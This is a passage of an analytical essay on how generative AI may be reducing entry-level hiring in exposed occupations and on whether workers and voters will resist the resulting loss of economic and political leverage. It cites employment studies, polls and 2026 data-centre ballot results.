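Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap, and some of their results give reason to doubt it. In a version of the data that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. After the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the difference halved to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Education may be the explanation, or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

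Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in government data. They measured how far young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind other young workers, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. By the end of 2025, employment records from 21 states showed a relative fall of about 16 per cent. A national household survey that ran to September 2026 showed a fall of about 12 per cent, but it nearly vanished when they gave each combination of occupation and state equal weight. In the survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed since 2022, while the number in other occupations had grown by about 8 per cent. If that is right, even young workers in exposed occupations have, as a group, mostly missed out on growth rather than lost existing jobs.

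Meng and Chen also found relative falls of similar size around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, so other shocks can evidently produce this pattern. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they didn't. The recent fall is also well outside the usual range for periods without a downturn.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, using online CVs and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at both kinds of firm from 2015 to 2022. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to the other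 firms. Senior employment showed no similar change.

This is better evidence about AI than a comparison of occupations, but adopters are much larger than other firms and differ in other ways. The fall also began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If the firms expected too much of AI, they may start hiring juniors again.

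Results from other countries vary. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found that by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed Swedish occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones. They compared jobs within the same employers, so company-wide hiring freezes can't explain the difference. They attribute the wider fall in Swedish job advertisements to rising interest rates, not AI. Researchers using a similar method in Finland found no comparable effect on young workers, and Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no early-career decline tied to AI adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the early evidence as mixed, with no discernible effect on overall employment in Denmark or the United States but slower junior hiring at highly exposed British firms.

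Young people in the United States and Sweden are probably finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI. How much AI has contributed to this is much less certain, and most workers have not been affected at all.

### Attrition or layoffs?

The payroll, CV and Swedish studies all attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring. In the payroll data, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs across occupations, and at least as much so in highly exposed ones. Mass layoffs would have increased departures. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at AI-adopting firms also became less likely to leave, but hiring fell by much more. In Sweden, the change in departures was about a quarter as large as the change in hiring.

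Swedish employers have a particular reason to shrink this way, because the law generally makes them dismiss their newest staff first. Most American employers face no such rule, yet they seem to have done much the same.

Meng and Chen show that the share of the relative decline due to hiring depends partly on how researchers count people who start and leave a job within the same quarter. If researchers include everyone, such a person counts as both a hire and a departure, and hiring accounts for only about 20 per cent of the relative decline that hiring and departures produced together. If they include only people still on the payroll when the quarter ends, that person counts as neither, and hiring accounts for about 60 per cent. Departures also include people who quit, so neither method measures layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among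 exposed graduates in California.

Attrition is still the better-supported account, and it affects who gets help as well as who protests. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that graduates who never find a first job may not have worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, so they may barely appear in the social insurance system. This would be the kind of drift that most interested Hacker, because a programme for people who lose a job would be failing to cover the newer risk of never getting one.

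### Jedlička's case that people will fight back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička points out that these accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. AI replaces workers, the workers lose influence, and replacing more of them becomes easier. The accounts leave out the opposing feedback, in which people see what is happening, object and slow it down.

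One source of such feedback is how people interpret AI, since they respond to what they believe it is doing, whether or not they are right. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take people's jobs could likewise change politics before many jobs are lost.

People can then organise around such beliefs. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising than those of the past because many are skilled professionals. Conflict could follow between people whose income depends on the AI industry and people it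 has pushed out.

Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of job protection and market regulation than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same smooth way. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting extremely powerful AI. This break could come before the technology does, and might even prevent it.

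The omission is real, and the history makes it hard to believe that the public would be wholly passive. But the Luddites and the Swing rioters are evidence only that people resist new machines, which doesn't mean they succeed. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. Expectations can also speed up a loss of leverage. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, employers cut junior hiring because of what they thought AI would soon be able to do.

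Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect that security forces with AI could contain it. In a post criticising an article by the company Mechanize, Kulveit argued that complete technological determinism denies human agency, and that a civilisation acting intentionally could choose its path through technology. Kulveit added that humanity isn't very coordinated at present. The two sides therefore agree that people could resist, and disagree mainly about whether they would resist effectively and early enough.

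Jedlička acknowledges that people could lose power gradually for years before suddenly revolting. That would be a serious problem if they had lost much of their power by then.

### What Americans say about AI

A national poll in late September 2026 suggests that many people are concerned about AI before they lose anything to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults surveyed held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control.

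Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to some of the respondents for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, still had his job but was already imagining self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. Jedlička has this kind of anticipation in mind, and it appeared when researchers could find no widespread job losses from AI.

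The poll is weaker evidence that people would defend their leverage. People can tell a pollster that workers matter without giving anything up, and about half of adults gave similar importance to promoting innovation, which could conflict with protecting jobs. "Human control" is also ambiguous, because an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly is under human control even if the owner uses it to replace everybody else.

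Worried voters also have no obvious party to turn to. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Galvin and Hacker's work on drift suggests that voters rarely reverse a loss until politicians or activists take up the issue. But a party might see so many uncommitted voters as an opportunity.

### What the data centre votes were about

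On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures that voters approved, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, such as proposals to rezone land for them. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

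Places that hold such a vote probably have unusually strong opposition to data centres, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. But *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted.

Trapnell reports that people worried about the water, electricity and land the buildings use, and about noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions energy bills and local control. These problems are local and easy to see, and opponents can organise before construction starts. Drift is hard to see and to organise against in advance, so the votes are poor evidence that people would resist it.

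Blocking a data centre may not protect workers' bargaining power. Piqua, Ohio, approved a full ban on data centres, but an accountant there gains no leverage if her employer can use AI that runs in another state. She would benefit only if enough places refused data centres to make AI scarcer or more expensive.

The votes do show that some people still have leverage over AI companies. Developers need land, power and permission to build, and the more computing they want, the more a town's consent is worth. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for certain large developments, including data centres that would need over 20 megawatts. A town could in principle ask for help for displaced workers in return for its consent. But only places where somebody wants to build have this leverage, and they lose much of it once the building is up.

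### Speed, blame and benchmarks

AI may erode leverage much faster than inflation erodes a benefit. At ordinary rates of inflation, a frozen payment takes decades to lose half its value, whereas the payroll gap for young workers grew from 15 to 19 per cent in eleven months. People have less time to get used to a fast loss, so they will probably resent it more. They also have less time to respond, and past repairs have been slow, with Congress taking nearly four decades to add a drug benefit to Medicare.

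If experienced workers started losing jobs quickly and legislatures responded within a year or two, that would suggest the speed of the change was helping people resist. A gap that kept widening for years while politicians argued about whether AI was responsible would suggest the opposite.

AI also offers more visible targets for blame than most drift does, including famous companies, well-known executives and very large data centers. Trapnell reports that Ohio's Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Jedlička adds that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them.

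However, the employer who decides not to fill a job is usually not an AI company, and may only be copying its competitors. If people blame a nearby data centre instead, the employer can carry on as before. More strikes and laws about how employers use AI, like the screenwriters' campaign, would show that people were directing their anger at someone who could restore some of their leverage. A movement that won cheaper electricity and then dissolved would be evidence that they were not.

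People need a benchmark to show that they've lost something. Campaigners for a higher minimum wage can use a price index. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* is now a rough equivalent for entry-level jobs, publicly tracking the gap between workers who are more and less exposed to AI. But it compares exposed workers with where they would be if they had kept pace with the others, and much of the gap disappears once researchers account for education. The dashboard also depends on one company's payroll records, whereas Sweden's tax authority collects monthly information on everyone on each employer's payroll.

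Leverage itself has no accepted measure. One option is to record how much output employers lose to strikes, and whether that amount falls as firms adopt AI. If governments published these figures and unions used them in negotiations, people would have a much better chance of noticing that they were losing leverage. If even the employment figures are still disputed after several more years of data, campaigners will face the same problem as the uninsured worker who blames a health plan that never passed.

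### Losing the means of repair

AI could lead to a worse outcome than ordinary drift, mainly because it could weaken the people who would have to reverse it. People have mostly reversed drift by using their leverage as strikers, taxpayers and voters. Inflation eroded Florida's minimum wage, for example, but it did not reduce voters' power to raise it. AI, by contrast, could weaken strikes and reduce governments' need for workers' taxes. Slower hiring can also weaken unions, because a firm that stops recruiting junior workers stops supplying its union with new members.

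An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose workers' bargaining power starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a year, while a campaign at full strength can win back 6 points a year. If the campaign's strength never changes, workers can wait ten years, until their power has fallen to 50, and still reverse the decline.

Now suppose the campaign weakens in proportion to the workers' bargaining power. At 50, it can win back only 3 points a year, so the decline continues. The campaign can succeed only if it starts before bargaining power falls below about 83, the level at which its gains of roughly 5 points a year (6 × 0.83) just offset the decline. That leaves a little over three years. If half of the campaign's strength comes from votes that keep their full force, the threshold drops to about 67, and workers have more than six years.

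Much therefore depends on whether votes still influence governments that need people less. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the optimistic view that political remedies will remain available because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The data centre results support this so far, since well-funded developers lost nearly everywhere. But those voters, like the pensioners who defended their benefits, live in a country that still depends on workers.

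Some evidence should appear long before that changes. If strikes started to fail more often at firms where AI can do the strikers' work than at similar firms where it can't, this would suggest that the means of repair were eroding. It would also be evidence of erosion if state governments that had come to rely on tax from data centres overrode local bans on them, as Alabama's legislature overrode Birmingham's minimum wage. It would count against the hypothesis if unions won limits on AI by striking at heavily automated firms, or if legislatures raised taxes on AI companies while labour's share of output was falling.
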